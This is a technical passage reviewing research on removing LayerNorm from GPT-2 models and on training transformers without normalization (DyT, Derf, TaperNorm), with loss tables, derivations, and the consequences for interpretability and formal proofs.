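Disabling the LayerNorms in all layers at once ruined the model. Its loss either stayed far above 20 or became NaN. Assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257\approx10.8$, so the altered model was much worse than random guessing. Disabling the LayerNorms one after another, with a little fine-tuning in between, caused only temporary jumps in the loss. Toward the end, Heimersheim also removed the separate constants for the special tokens.

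The best run took 1,200 steps of about half a million tokens each and reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. A copy fine-tuned the same way but with its LayerNorms kept reached 2.966. On the Pile, a more varied collection that includes program code and legal documents, the loss was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, was 29.5 per cent without LayerNorm and 30.0 with it. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so this test can show little about a model as small as GPT-2 Small.

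Heimersheim roughly estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. That is a considerable drop in performance for a commercial model. Heimersheim did not expect developers to accept it, and aimed instead to produce a model that is easier to study.

### Removing LayerNorm in larger models

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. Their replacement for LayerNorm is

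$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma$ over the tokens in a batch of text at the moment of removal. From then on $\bar\sigma$ stays the same for every token, and the whole operation can be folded into the next layer. Heimersheim had calculated the constants before fine-tuning began, but the model's typical $\sigma$ drifts as its weights change. In the two larger models an outdated constant produced sudden large changes, so Baroni and colleagues kept updating a moving average until each LayerNorm's turn came.

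They treated the LayerNorm before each attention layer as two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, so GPT-2 XL required 145 separate removals. For each kind of LayerNorm, they worked from the first block to the last. The table gives the fine-tuning steps at which the removals took place.

| LayerNorm removed | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feed-forward layers | steps 20 to 42, one every 2 steps | steps 50 to 238, one every 4 steps |
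| Before queries and keys | steps 44 to 66, one every 2 steps | steps 242 to 430, one every 4 steps |
| Before values | steps 68 to 101, one every 3 steps | steps 434 to 716, one every 6 steps |
| Before the output matrix | step 104 | step 722 |
| End of fine-tuning | step 300 | step 800 |

The feed-forward removals, which came first, caused the largest jumps in the loss. But gradients exploded most often during the value removals, sometimes ruining the run. In some trial runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove the feed-forward or the query-key LayerNorms from all blocks at once, but they always had to pause between removals of the value LayerNorms. One likely reason is that the attention weights still add up to one after the softmax, which limits the damage from badly scaled queries and keys, while a value vector of the wrong length goes straight into the residual stream.

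The second addition was an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during fine-tuning. It applies to the stream just before the final LayerNorm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\sigma_i-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of token $i$'s vector, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_i$ over all tokens except the first one and the document markers. The penalty also applies to the excluded tokens, so it pushes their $\sigma_i$ toward those of the other tokens. If every token had the same $\sigma$, replacing the LayerNorm's division by $\sigma$ with division by that constant would change nothing.

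Fine-tuning therefore changes the weights so that normalization matters less. The original GPT-2 may have used the differences in $\sigma$, even though fine-tuning succeeded.

### What removal costs

Baroni and colleagues compared each LayerNorm-free model to the original GPT-2 and to an equally fine-tuned control that kept its LayerNorms. They measured the loss on OpenWebText, on the Pile, and on a filtered version of the Pile. The filter removes every passage containing tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs and page-break characters.

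| Model | Text | Original | Control | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 |
| Small | Pile | 2.8450 | 2.8511 | 2.8852 |
| Small | Pile, filtered | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 |
| Medium | Pile | 2.5163 | 2.5752 | 2.6579 |
| Medium | Pile, filtered | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 |
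| Large | Pile | 2.5320 | 2.6233 | 2.7504 |
| Large | Pile, filtered | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 |
| XL | Pile | 2.4436 | 2.4673 | 130.2197 |
| XL | Pile, filtered | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 |

Additional training on OpenWebText gives the models without LayerNorm a lower loss on that dataset than the original models at every size, but it hurts performance on the Pile. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large with its LayerNorms in place raised its loss on the filtered Pile by 0.073 nats, and removing them added only 0.009. Compared with control models fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, removal raised loss by 0.014 to 0.067 nats on OpenWebText and by 0.009 to 0.065 on the filtered Pile.

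Removing LayerNorm raises the loss on OpenWebText most for the smallest model, but the increase doesn't fall steadily with size. As a share of the difference in loss between a model and the next smaller one, it rises from about 9 per cent for Medium to 13 for Large and 18 for XL. These figures come from one released model per size, each with its own fine-tuning settings, so the trend may not mean much.

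Fine-tuning for longer didn't close the gap, as the model without LayerNorm and the control kept improving at about the same rate. Baroni and colleagues infer that LayerNorm gives a small lasting benefit. In a later post, they add that the removal procedure might be partly responsible. The results for GPT-2 Small support this. Heimersheim's best run ended with a loss 0.034 nats above its control on OpenWebText, about half the 0.067 that Baroni and colleagues found, although both had removed every LayerNorm from the same model. The two experiments differed in the length of fine-tuning and the removal schedule, among other things, and at least part of the gap seems to depend on such choices.

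### Three texts with a loss in the millions

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had a median loss per token of 1.09 on the unfiltered Pile, close to the original model's 1.01. Its mean loss was 130 because of three sequences out of 10,000, which contain part of a court opinion, program code and the header of a program file. The loss on some of their tokens reached hundreds of thousands of nats, and up to 5 million in the worst cases.

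The test covered about 10.2 million tokens, so an average of 130 means a total excess of roughly 1.3 billion nats. Spread over three sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is more than 400,000 nats per token. All three sequences contain tokens or combinations of tokens that never appeared during fine-tuning, such as a page break or a tab after a new line. In each sequence, the loss first rose above 50 at one of these. Further on it became enormous and stayed so for nearly all the remaining tokens.

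LayerNorm would have prevented this. Before applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the final LayerNorm gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt d$, so the weights set an upper limit on the next-token scores. Without LayerNorm, a vector a thousand times longer than usual produces scores about a thousand times larger, and the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Later tokens can attend to the oversized vectors, which probably explains why the damage spread.

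A model can avoid this failure even without LayerNorm. Kanavalau and colleagues phased out all of GPT-2 XL's LayerNorms together, with a penalty that holds the final vectors at a fixed size. Their model had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, still 0.18 above the control. On OpenWebText the same model was only 0.05 above the control, so removing LayerNorm again raised the loss more on unfamiliar text.

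### What changes inside the model

In GPT-2 with LayerNorm, the first token's vector becomes very long in the early blocks. In GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at one attention layer, while the other tokens' vectors stay much shorter. In the version without LayerNorm, the first token's vector keeps a length of about 300 to 500 throughout. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. Dividing by $\sigma$ shrinks an overlong vector before it enters the next layer, whereas a fixed scale would leave it seven times too long, which may explain why the vector becomes shorter when LayerNorm is removed.

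Many researchers have linked this long vector to attention sinks. Baroni and colleagues found that 55.3 per cent of heads in the original GPT-2 Medium placed at least 30 per cent of their attention on the first token, compared with 45.3 per cent after LayerNorm was removed. Most sinks survived even though the first token's vector was no longer unusually long, so the model must have another way of directing attention to that token.

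Removal also disabled a small group of neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described them in 2024 as neurons that regulate how confident the model is. These confidence neurons have large output weights, yet they write in directions that the output matrix nearly ignores, so they barely favour any token over another. Suppose the stream is $r$ and such a neuron adds $a\,n$, where $n$ is its output direction and $a$ its activation. Leaving aside $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the subtraction of the mean, the scores for the next token are

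$$z=\frac{W_U(r+a\,n)}{\sigma(r+a\,n)}\approx\frac{W_U\,r}{\sigma(r+a\,n)}\qquad\text{because } W_U\,n\approx0$$

A larger $a$ makes the stream longer, which raises $\sigma$ and shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent, and halving the scores changes them to 73 and 27 per cent. If a constant replaces $\sigma$ in the denominator, the neuron has almost no effect on the output.

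Experiments support this account. Baroni and colleagues fixed the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by only about 0.1 per cent. (Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so low entropy means high confidence.) In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither entropy nor loss, even though the neurons had the same large weights pointing in nearly the same directions. The neurons' effect was already weaker in the control, and Baroni and colleagues found it was much smaller in the largest models.

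### Are models without LayerNorm overconfident?

Baroni and colleagues conclude that all their models without LayerNorm are overconfident compared with their counterparts that have it, as one might expect when the confidence neurons no longer work. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions was 2.86 nats in the original and 2.53 in the version without LayerNorm.

For GPT-2 XL, the paper's own measurements suggest that fine-tuning, not the removal of LayerNorm, lowered the entropy. On 1,000 passages from the filtered Pile, the entropy was 2.396 for the original model, 2.358 for the control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm kept, and 2.381 for the model without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was therefore less confident than the control. Its calibration, or how closely its probabilities match how often it is right, was slightly worse, with an average error of 0.025 compared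 with 0.022 for both the original and the control.

The confidence neurons don't explain most of the gap in loss either. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the three strongest of them in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to the level of the model without LayerNorm, about 2.785 nats. But the control's loss remained about 0.06 nats lower, nearly the whole difference between the two models on the filtered Pile. Losing these neurons can therefore account for the extra confidence of the small model without LayerNorm, but not for most of its worse predictions. Perhaps the attention and feed-forward layers work less precisely when the size of their inputs varies.

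### What researchers gain from a model without LayerNorm

Removal makes one common method of analysis exact. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a head's output, by itself, raises or lowers the score of a possible next token. It takes the vector $c$ that the head added to the stream, divides it by the $\sigma$ of the complete stream, and multiplies it by the output matrix. But $c$ is itself part of the stream, and without it $\sigma$ would be different. The true direct effect is therefore

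$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\big[\mathrm{LN}(r)-\mathrm{LN}(r-c)\big]W_U$$

where $r$ is now a row vector, the stream after the last block. Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error of the estimate was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect. In the control it was 58 per cent, and in the model without LayerNorm it was zero.

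The zero follows from the algebra, since with a fixed scale the difference in the brackets depends only on $c$. The 49 per cent is more informative because it shows how far off the usual estimate can be in a model with LayerNorm. Heimersheim argued that GPT-2 Small's recovery made it unlikely that treating $\sigma$ as a constant hides important behaviour. That may be true of the model's behaviour as a whole, but the approximation can still be badly wrong for individual heads.

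A second method did not improve. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. This shows which vectors matter to the answer, but each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from the gradient, as if the model responded to the new vector in a straight line:

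$$\Delta\approx\nabla_{a}f(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\cdot\big(a(x_{\mathrm{clean}})-a(x_{\mathrm{corr}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the prompt that leads to the right answer, $x_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is the altered prompt, $a$ is the copied vector, and $f$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. The estimate is especially poor for the residual stream, and many researchers blamed LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to choose the right one of two people's names. Averaged over the layers, the estimate was no better without LayerNorm than in the control. The change was −0.026, slightly for the worse, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. The remaining errors probably come from the softmax and the feed-forward layers, which are also nonlinear.

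Removing LayerNorm also helps with formal proofs about small parts of a model. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The model used a different attention function and a simpler feed-forward nonlinearity, both easier for proof software to handle. Its loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087. This is less than in the other experiments on models of that size, but the model had trained for 5,000 extra steps, and Somani had no control with the same extra training. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 57.2 to 52.5, which suggests that the extra steps offset part of the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm.

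The benefit for proofs comes from the last step of the model. Without normalization, the score of each token is a linear function of the final stream. Let $m$ be the lead of the chosen token $y$ over a rival $t$, and let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be their columns in the output matrix. If every entry of the stream may change by up to $\epsilon$ (here the size of a disturbance), the choice of $y$ over $t$ is safe exactly when

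$$m>\epsilon\,\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Somani used this test in a proof that the relevant part of the model chose correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark for each of 1,280 listed prompts. The proof also showed that small disturbances of the final stream could not change the choice. Somani also had to replace an attention head with a short program and retrain its outputs, so the proof applies to this rebuilt model and not to one that learned the task in the ordinary way.

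Findings about a model without LayerNorm may not hold for the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution when using their models as stand-ins. Findings that involve the first token or the model's confidence are unlikely to transfer, because those changed most.

### How much does the finished GPT-2 need LayerNorm?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Baroni and colleagues made in the abstract of their first version, that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a September 2025 workshop version, they wrote instead that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance once training is over. In the version for a 2026 conference, they limited this statement to the models they tested and changed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

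The original claim doesn't distinguish between whether the released GPT-2 models depend on LayerNorm and whether they can be fine-tuned to work without it. OpenAI's released models do depend on it, since fixing all the scales without fine-tuning breaks them. They also use it to adjust their confidence. But fine-tuning them to work nearly as well without LayerNorm takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training, or about 1 per cent for XL. Their loss on ordinary text rises by a few hundredths of a nat.

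LayerNorm's contribution is also easiest to miss when measured by average loss on ordinary text, because a part that keeps the model stable on rare, strange inputs will hardly affect an average over web pages. The collapse occurred on only three sequences, and Kanavalau and colleagues show that another removal procedure can avoid such a collapse. But when a text does trigger it, the model's predictions are useless for most of the text that follows.

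### Models newer than GPT-2

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a large model with a more recent design. Kanavalau and colleagues used the same four GPT-2 models, and Somani's model is a variant of the smallest one. Baroni and colleagues began work on Pythia, a family of open models from 2023, but ran out of time. Their slides for an April 2026 conference talk still list three open questions: whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, why the models become overconfident, and what makes the procedure unstable.

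Computing time and instability are greater obstacles to removing LayerNorm from larger models than the amount of text needed. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but needed less than three times as many fine-tuning steps, while computing time on one GPU rose from 1.5 hours to 26. Heimersheim's original procedure worked on the two smaller models, but on Large and XL the gradients exploded until Baroni and colleagues added the moving average and the auxiliary loss. Even then, they had to search for suitable settings and sometimes restart from a saved copy. Many current models are far larger than GPT-2 XL, and some have individual entries in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. A single fixed scale might work much less well for such a stream.

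## What does normalization do in training, and can it be left out from the start?

The GPT-2 models that work without LayerNorm were all trained with it, and it was removed only during a short fine-tuning stage at the end. Leaving normalization out from the start is harder, because it controls the size of activations and gradients while the weights are still random.

### How normalization steadies training

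Without normalization, the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream grows roughly in proportion to the stream's length. If each addition is as long as the stream and points in an unrelated direction, the squared length of the stream doubles at every layer. After the 24 layers of GPT-2 Small (12 attention and 12 feed-forward), the stream is $2^{12}=4{,}096$ times as long as at the start. With pre-norm, every layer receives a vector of standard size, so its output doesn't grow with the stream. If each addition is instead as long as the initial stream, the final stream is only $\sqrt{25}=5$ times as long as at the start.

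*Peri-LN* (2025) cites earlier work that found such exponential growth in untrained models without normalization. For pre-norm, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that the expected squared length after $l$ blocks lies between $(1+l/2)\,d$ and $(1+3l/2)\,d$ when the weights are random. (The proof assumes a single head that at first attends equally to all tokens.)

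The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition, an arrangement known as post-norm. With $f$ for an attention or feed-forward layer, each update is

$$x\leftarrow\mathrm{LN}\big(x+f(x)\big)$$

Post-norm keeps the stream at a standard size, but it leaves large gradients near the output. LayerNorm multiplies the gradient passing backward through it by about $\sqrt d/\lVert x\rVert$, where $x$ is its input vector and $d$ is the vector's dimension, so a longer input makes the gradient smaller. In a pre-norm model with $L$ layers, the stream is long by the time it reaches the final LayerNorm, which therefore divides the gradients by about $\sqrt L$. In a post-norm model, the input to each LayerNorm has the same length at any depth, so the gradients in the last layer don't shrink as the model gets deeper.

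Engineers dealt with these gradients by using warm-up, starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over thousands of steps. Xiong and colleagues trained a post-norm model to translate German into English. It reached about 34 BLEU with 4,000 steps of warm-up and 8.45 without any. With 500 steps, it reached 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. A pre-norm model reached about 34 without warm-up, and it was as good after nine epochs as the post-norm model was after 15.

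Pre-norm became the usual choice, but *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that a pre-norm model's residual stream can still grow exponentially over the layers. While other researchers were trying to do without normalization, the developers of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 added more of it, normalizing each layer's output as well as its input.

### Replacing normalization with a fixed curve

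Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained models in which a simple function takes the place of every normalization layer. They call it Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Each DyT layer has its own learned $\alpha$, which, unlike $\sigma$, is the same for every token.

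The idea came from plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorms against their outputs. LayerNorm divides all entries of one token's vector by the same $\sigma$, so the points for that token lie on a straight line. A token with extreme entries has a large $\sigma$, so its line is flatter. Leaving aside the mean, an entry of 1 in a vector with $\sigma=1$ stays at 1, while an entry of 50 in a vector with $\sigma=10$ becomes 5. The lines of many tokens, plotted together, form an S. Zhu and colleagues saw this in the deeper layers of models for images and speech, where about 99 per cent of the points lay in the straight middle part.

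Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derives the curve from RMSNorm. Without $\gamma$, each output entry $y_i$ responds to each input entry $x_j$ according to

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\Big(\delta_{ij}-\frac{y_iy_j}{d}\Big)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Now ignore the effect of each entry on the others, and replace the length $\lVert x\rVert$ with a constant, written here as $1/\alpha$. This leaves $dy/dx=\alpha\sqrt d\,(1-y^2/d)$, and the solution that passes through zero is $y=\sqrt d\,\tanh(\alpha x)$.

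Stollenwerk also found a function that copies RMSNorm's treatment of extreme entries more exactly, $y=\sqrt d\,x/\sqrt{\beta+x^2}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. But a closer copy isn't necessarily a better replacement. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried a curve of this shape in an image classifier, which reached 82.3 per cent accuracy, the same as with LayerNorm, compared with 82.6 per cent with tanh.

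For language, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens of the Pile. With DyT, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters ended with a training loss 0.01 nats higher than with RMSNorm. The two methods' losses matched to two decimals at 34 billion parameters (1.50) and 70 billion (1.45). At each size, the two methods had the same average score on 15 benchmarks.

These results required some tuning. Zhu and colleagues added a learned scale after the embedding and searched for good starting values of $\alpha$ by training each model on 30 billion tokens. The best values were 0.8 before attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.2 and 0.05 respectively for the 70-billion-parameter model.

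DyT doesn't compute any statistic of the token's vector, but it is nonlinear, so the next layer's weights cannot absorb it. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the nonlinearity matters by removing tanh and keeping $\alpha$, which leaves something close to the fixed scale that works in a fine-tuned GPT-2. An image classifier trained this way reached 61.0 per cent accuracy and then diverged, whereas with tanh it reached 82.5 per cent.

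Chen and colleagues tested which curves can replace normalization, also in image classifiers. A straight line failed, but a line capped at a minimum and maximum value reached about 82 per cent accuracy. Curves without a limit also worked if they grew as slowly as a logarithm, but $x^{2/3}$ grew too fast. Training from the start seems to need something that limits extreme values, and several functions can do this.

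The best function in their search was the error function erf, another S-shaped curve. Their version, Derf, adds a learned shift $s$:

$$\mathrm{Derf}(x)=\gamma\odot\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{erf}(u)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^u e^{-t^2}\,dt$$

A GPT-2 Small trained from scratch had a validation loss of 2.94 on OpenWebText with LayerNorm, 2.97 with DyT and 2.94 with Derf. Derf beat LayerNorm on images, speech and DNA, but only matched it on language. LayerNorm gave GPT-2 the lowest training loss, 2.948 compared with 2.970 for Derf. Chen and colleagues found the same order of training losses in every model they tested, and conclude that Derf fits the training data less closely but generalizes better.

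### When the replacement does worse

DyT did much worse in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026). A GPT-2-style model with 64 million parameters, trained on 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text, had a validation loss of 3.63 with LayerNorm and 4.31 with DyT. With only 1 million tokens, DyT did better, with a loss of 6.82 compared to 9.38 for LayerNorm, because the LayerNorm model had memorized its training text. Verma argues that the flat ends of DyT's curve limit what the model can represent, which helps against memorization but hurts when there is enough text to learn from.

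Verma also trained six Llama-style models with DyT, and two of them barely improved on their starting loss. The cause appears to be Llama's type of feed-forward layer, which multiplies two signals together and so produces large values that push DyT into its flat range.

All of Verma's main runs lasted 5,000 steps and used fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or so. That low ratio cannot fully explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues, whose largest model used only about three tokens per parameter. But that model trained on 200 billion tokens with a tuned $\alpha$. Verma found that a larger $\alpha$ reduced DyT's disadvantage when training on 118 million tokens, so part of the gap may come from the choice of $\alpha$.

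*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) objects more generally that DyT doesn't limit how much the residual stream grows with depth, so stable training at large scale isn't guaranteed. The 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 blocks, trained without trouble, but other large DyT models may still be unstable.

*LENS* (2026) tests small Pythia models with both LayerNorm and the softmax replaced. A 14-million-parameter version trained from random weights did worse than the standard model on the same data. Altered models that started from the weights of a trained standard model recovered most of the standard performance. The changed softmax may be partly responsible for the difficulty of training from random weights, and the models that started from trained weights had two rounds of training. Still, the result fits the idea that a model can work with a part replaced even when it is hard to train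 that way from the start.

### Fading normalization out during training

Kanavalau and colleagues keep normalization at the start of training and fade it into a fixed scaling. Their layer, TaperNorm, mixes the two:

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(x;g)=g\,\frac{x}{r(x)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma,\qquad r(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\lVert x\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

With the gate $g$ at 1, this is ordinary RMSNorm. With $g$ at 0, it multiplies each entry by a fixed number, which the next layer's weights can absorb. The procedure has three stages:

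- For the first 5 per cent of training, $g$ stays at 1 while the program collects statistics on the vectors.
- The program then copies $\gamma$ into $\tilde\gamma$ and sets $c$ to the value that brings the fixed scaling as close as possible to RMSNorm's output. This value is $c^{*}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2/r(x)\big]\big/\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2\big]$, an average of $1/r(x)$ in which long vectors count most.
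- Over the rest of training, $g$ falls smoothly to 0, with the same value in every layer. The constant $c$ stays fixed, while $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ continue to learn.

Kanavalau and colleagues trained eight-block models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one version they faded only the normalization inside the blocks, and in another they faded the final normalization layer too. In both, they added a penalty on the size of the final vectors. The table gives the validation loss, averaged over six seeds.

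| Parameters | Normal RMSNorm | Faded inside the blocks | Faded everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.1538 | 2.1852 | 2.1930 |
| 3 million | 1.7561 | 1.7828 | 1.7874 |
| 9 million | 1.4620 | 1.4837 | 1.4837 |
| 30 million | 1.2768 | 1.2859 | 1.2868 |

Fading normalization inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.031 nats in the smallest model and by 0.009 in the largest. Fading the final normalization layer as well added at most 0.008. The figure for the 9-million-parameter model with all normalization faded excludes one seed with an unusually high loss, which suggests that this version is less reliable. The loss rose less in larger models, but they also trained for up to twice as many steps, and even the largest, with 30 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

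These models still used normalization while they learned. The gate was at about one half midway through training and reached zero only at the end, when most of the difference in loss appeared. The experiment therefore shows that normalization can be phased out during training. It does not show whether the same models could have started with the fixed scaling, and the failed image classifiers suggest that they might not have been able to.

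The method also works when fine-tuning GPT-2. Kanavalau and colleagues used a LayerNorm version of TaperNorm and the same number of steps as the earlier experiments that removed LayerNorms one at a time. The fade lasted from step 25 to step 100 for GPT-2 Small and from step 50 to step 700 for GPT-2 XL. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText.

| Model | LayerNorm kept | Removed one at a time | Faded inside the blocks | Faded everywhere |
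|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0584 | 3.0685 |
| Medium | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7550 | 2.7715 |
| Large | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6277 | 2.6230 |
| XL | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5144 | 2.5305 |

Neither method is better at every size. But the results show that GPT-2 can lose all its LayerNorms at the same time if the change is gradual, so the model broke down in Heimersheim's experiment because they were disabled suddenly.

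Keeping the final LayerNorm helped GPT-2 XL on unfamiliar text. Its loss on the unfiltered Pile was 0.06 nats above the control, compared with 0.18 when that layer was faded too. GPT-2 Large showed the opposite, with a gap of 0.16 when the layer was kept and 0.03 when it was faded, so these single runs don't support a general rule.

Removing normalization inside the blocks and folding its scales into the neighbouring weights also made the 30-million-parameter model generate text 15 to 18 per cent faster on one GPU.

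### Why the final normalization layer is different

The final normalization layer rescales the last residual-stream vector before the model computes next-token scores from it. Kanavalau and colleagues argue that this prevents the model from lowering its loss simply by making the vector longer.

Let $h$ be that vector, as a row, and let $W$ be the output matrix. Since normalization discards the length of $h$ (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$), the loss $\ell$ is constant along the direction of $h$, and its gradient has no component in that direction:

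$$\nabla_h\ell\cdot h=0$$

Without normalization, the scores are $z=hW$, and doubling $h$ doubles them all. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is $p-e_y$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct token $y$ and 0 elsewhere. It follows that

$$\nabla_h\ell\cdot h=(p-e_y)\cdot z=\sum_k p_kz_k-z_y$$

This is the probability-weighted average score minus the correct token's score. If the correct token's score exceeds every other score by at least $m>0$, this difference is at most $-(1-p_y)\,m$, which is negative, so a small step against the gradient makes $h$ longer.

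Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, whose scores are the two entries of $h$, and A is correct. The table shows the loss for three vectors that point in the same direction.

| $h$ | Loss without normalization | Loss with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| (4, 2) | 0.127 | 0.426 |
| (20, 10) | 0.00005 | 0.426 |

At $h=(2,1)$ the model gives A a probability of 0.731. The gradient of the loss is $(-0.269,\,0.269)$, and its dot product with $h$ is $-0.269$, so a small gradient descent step lengthens $h$. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $h$ to $(2.027,\,0.973)$ and raises its squared length from 5 to about 5.055. With RMSNorm, the length of $h$ doesn't affect the scores, so changing $h$ lowers the loss only if it turns the vector toward A. With these output weights, the lowest possible loss is 0.127, reached when the normalized vector is $(1,-1)$. Training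 could still raise the scores by enlarging $\gamma$ or the output matrix, because the final normalization layer only prevents it from raising them by lengthening $h$.

Training pushes the scores to grow only where the model is right. If B were the correct token, doubling $(2,1)$ would raise the loss from 1.313 to 2.127. If A followed in 73.1 per cent of such contexts and B in the rest, the pushes to grow and to shrink would cancel at $(2,1)$. The derivation therefore explains why scores are pushed to grow on individual tokens, but it doesn't prove that they grow without limit over a whole text. The scores did grow rapidly in the TinyStories experiments when Kanavalau and colleagues faded the final layer without a substitute.

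Their substitute is a penalty, $\lambda\,(r(h)-s)^2$, where $s$ is the typical size of the final vectors when the fade begins. It pushes the size of each vector toward $s$, which stays fixed. The penalty that Baroni and colleagues used compares each vector with the current average, so it would allow all the vectors to grow together. With the fixed target, the scores nearly stopped growing, and gradients inside the blocks became similar in size to those in models that kept the final normalization layer. Some control over the size of the final vector therefore seems to matter during training, but a normalization layer is only one way to provide it.

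### How much training compute does normalization save?

One can also measure a design choice by the computation it saves. If a model with the new design needs half as much computation as the old one to reach the same loss, the compute-equivalent gain is 2. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated such gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by changing one design choice at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

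| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm (both with RMSNorm) | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) to the AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary positional encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU to SwiGLU in the feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm (both pre-norm) | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule to another | under 1.05 |

The placement of normalization made the largest difference, while its exact formula made little difference. All of these models used normalization, so the figures don't measure the effect of leaving it out. Gundlach and colleagues also measured the gains at a very early stage of learning, at a loss of 5.3 nats (a perplexity of about 200). They point out that besides saving computation, RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more reliable.

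The gains may still hold for larger models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classes LayerNorm and rotary encoding as techniques that help at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that, as computation grows, old and new transformer designs improve at nearly the same rate, though their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

However, the gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built an older-style transformer with post-norm LayerNorm, sinusoidal encoding, GeLU and an older learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern design is 3.55 times as efficient. They measured an advantage of 1.33 times when comparing curves fitted across model sizes, and 2.7 times when comparing individual training runs. They attribute the gap to the parts of a modern transformer working well together, so that undoing one change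 alone can do more harm than it would in the older design. In the fitted curves, going back to post-norm alone increased the computation needed by more than undoing all the changes together did.

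## How can a transformer track word order without positional encodings?

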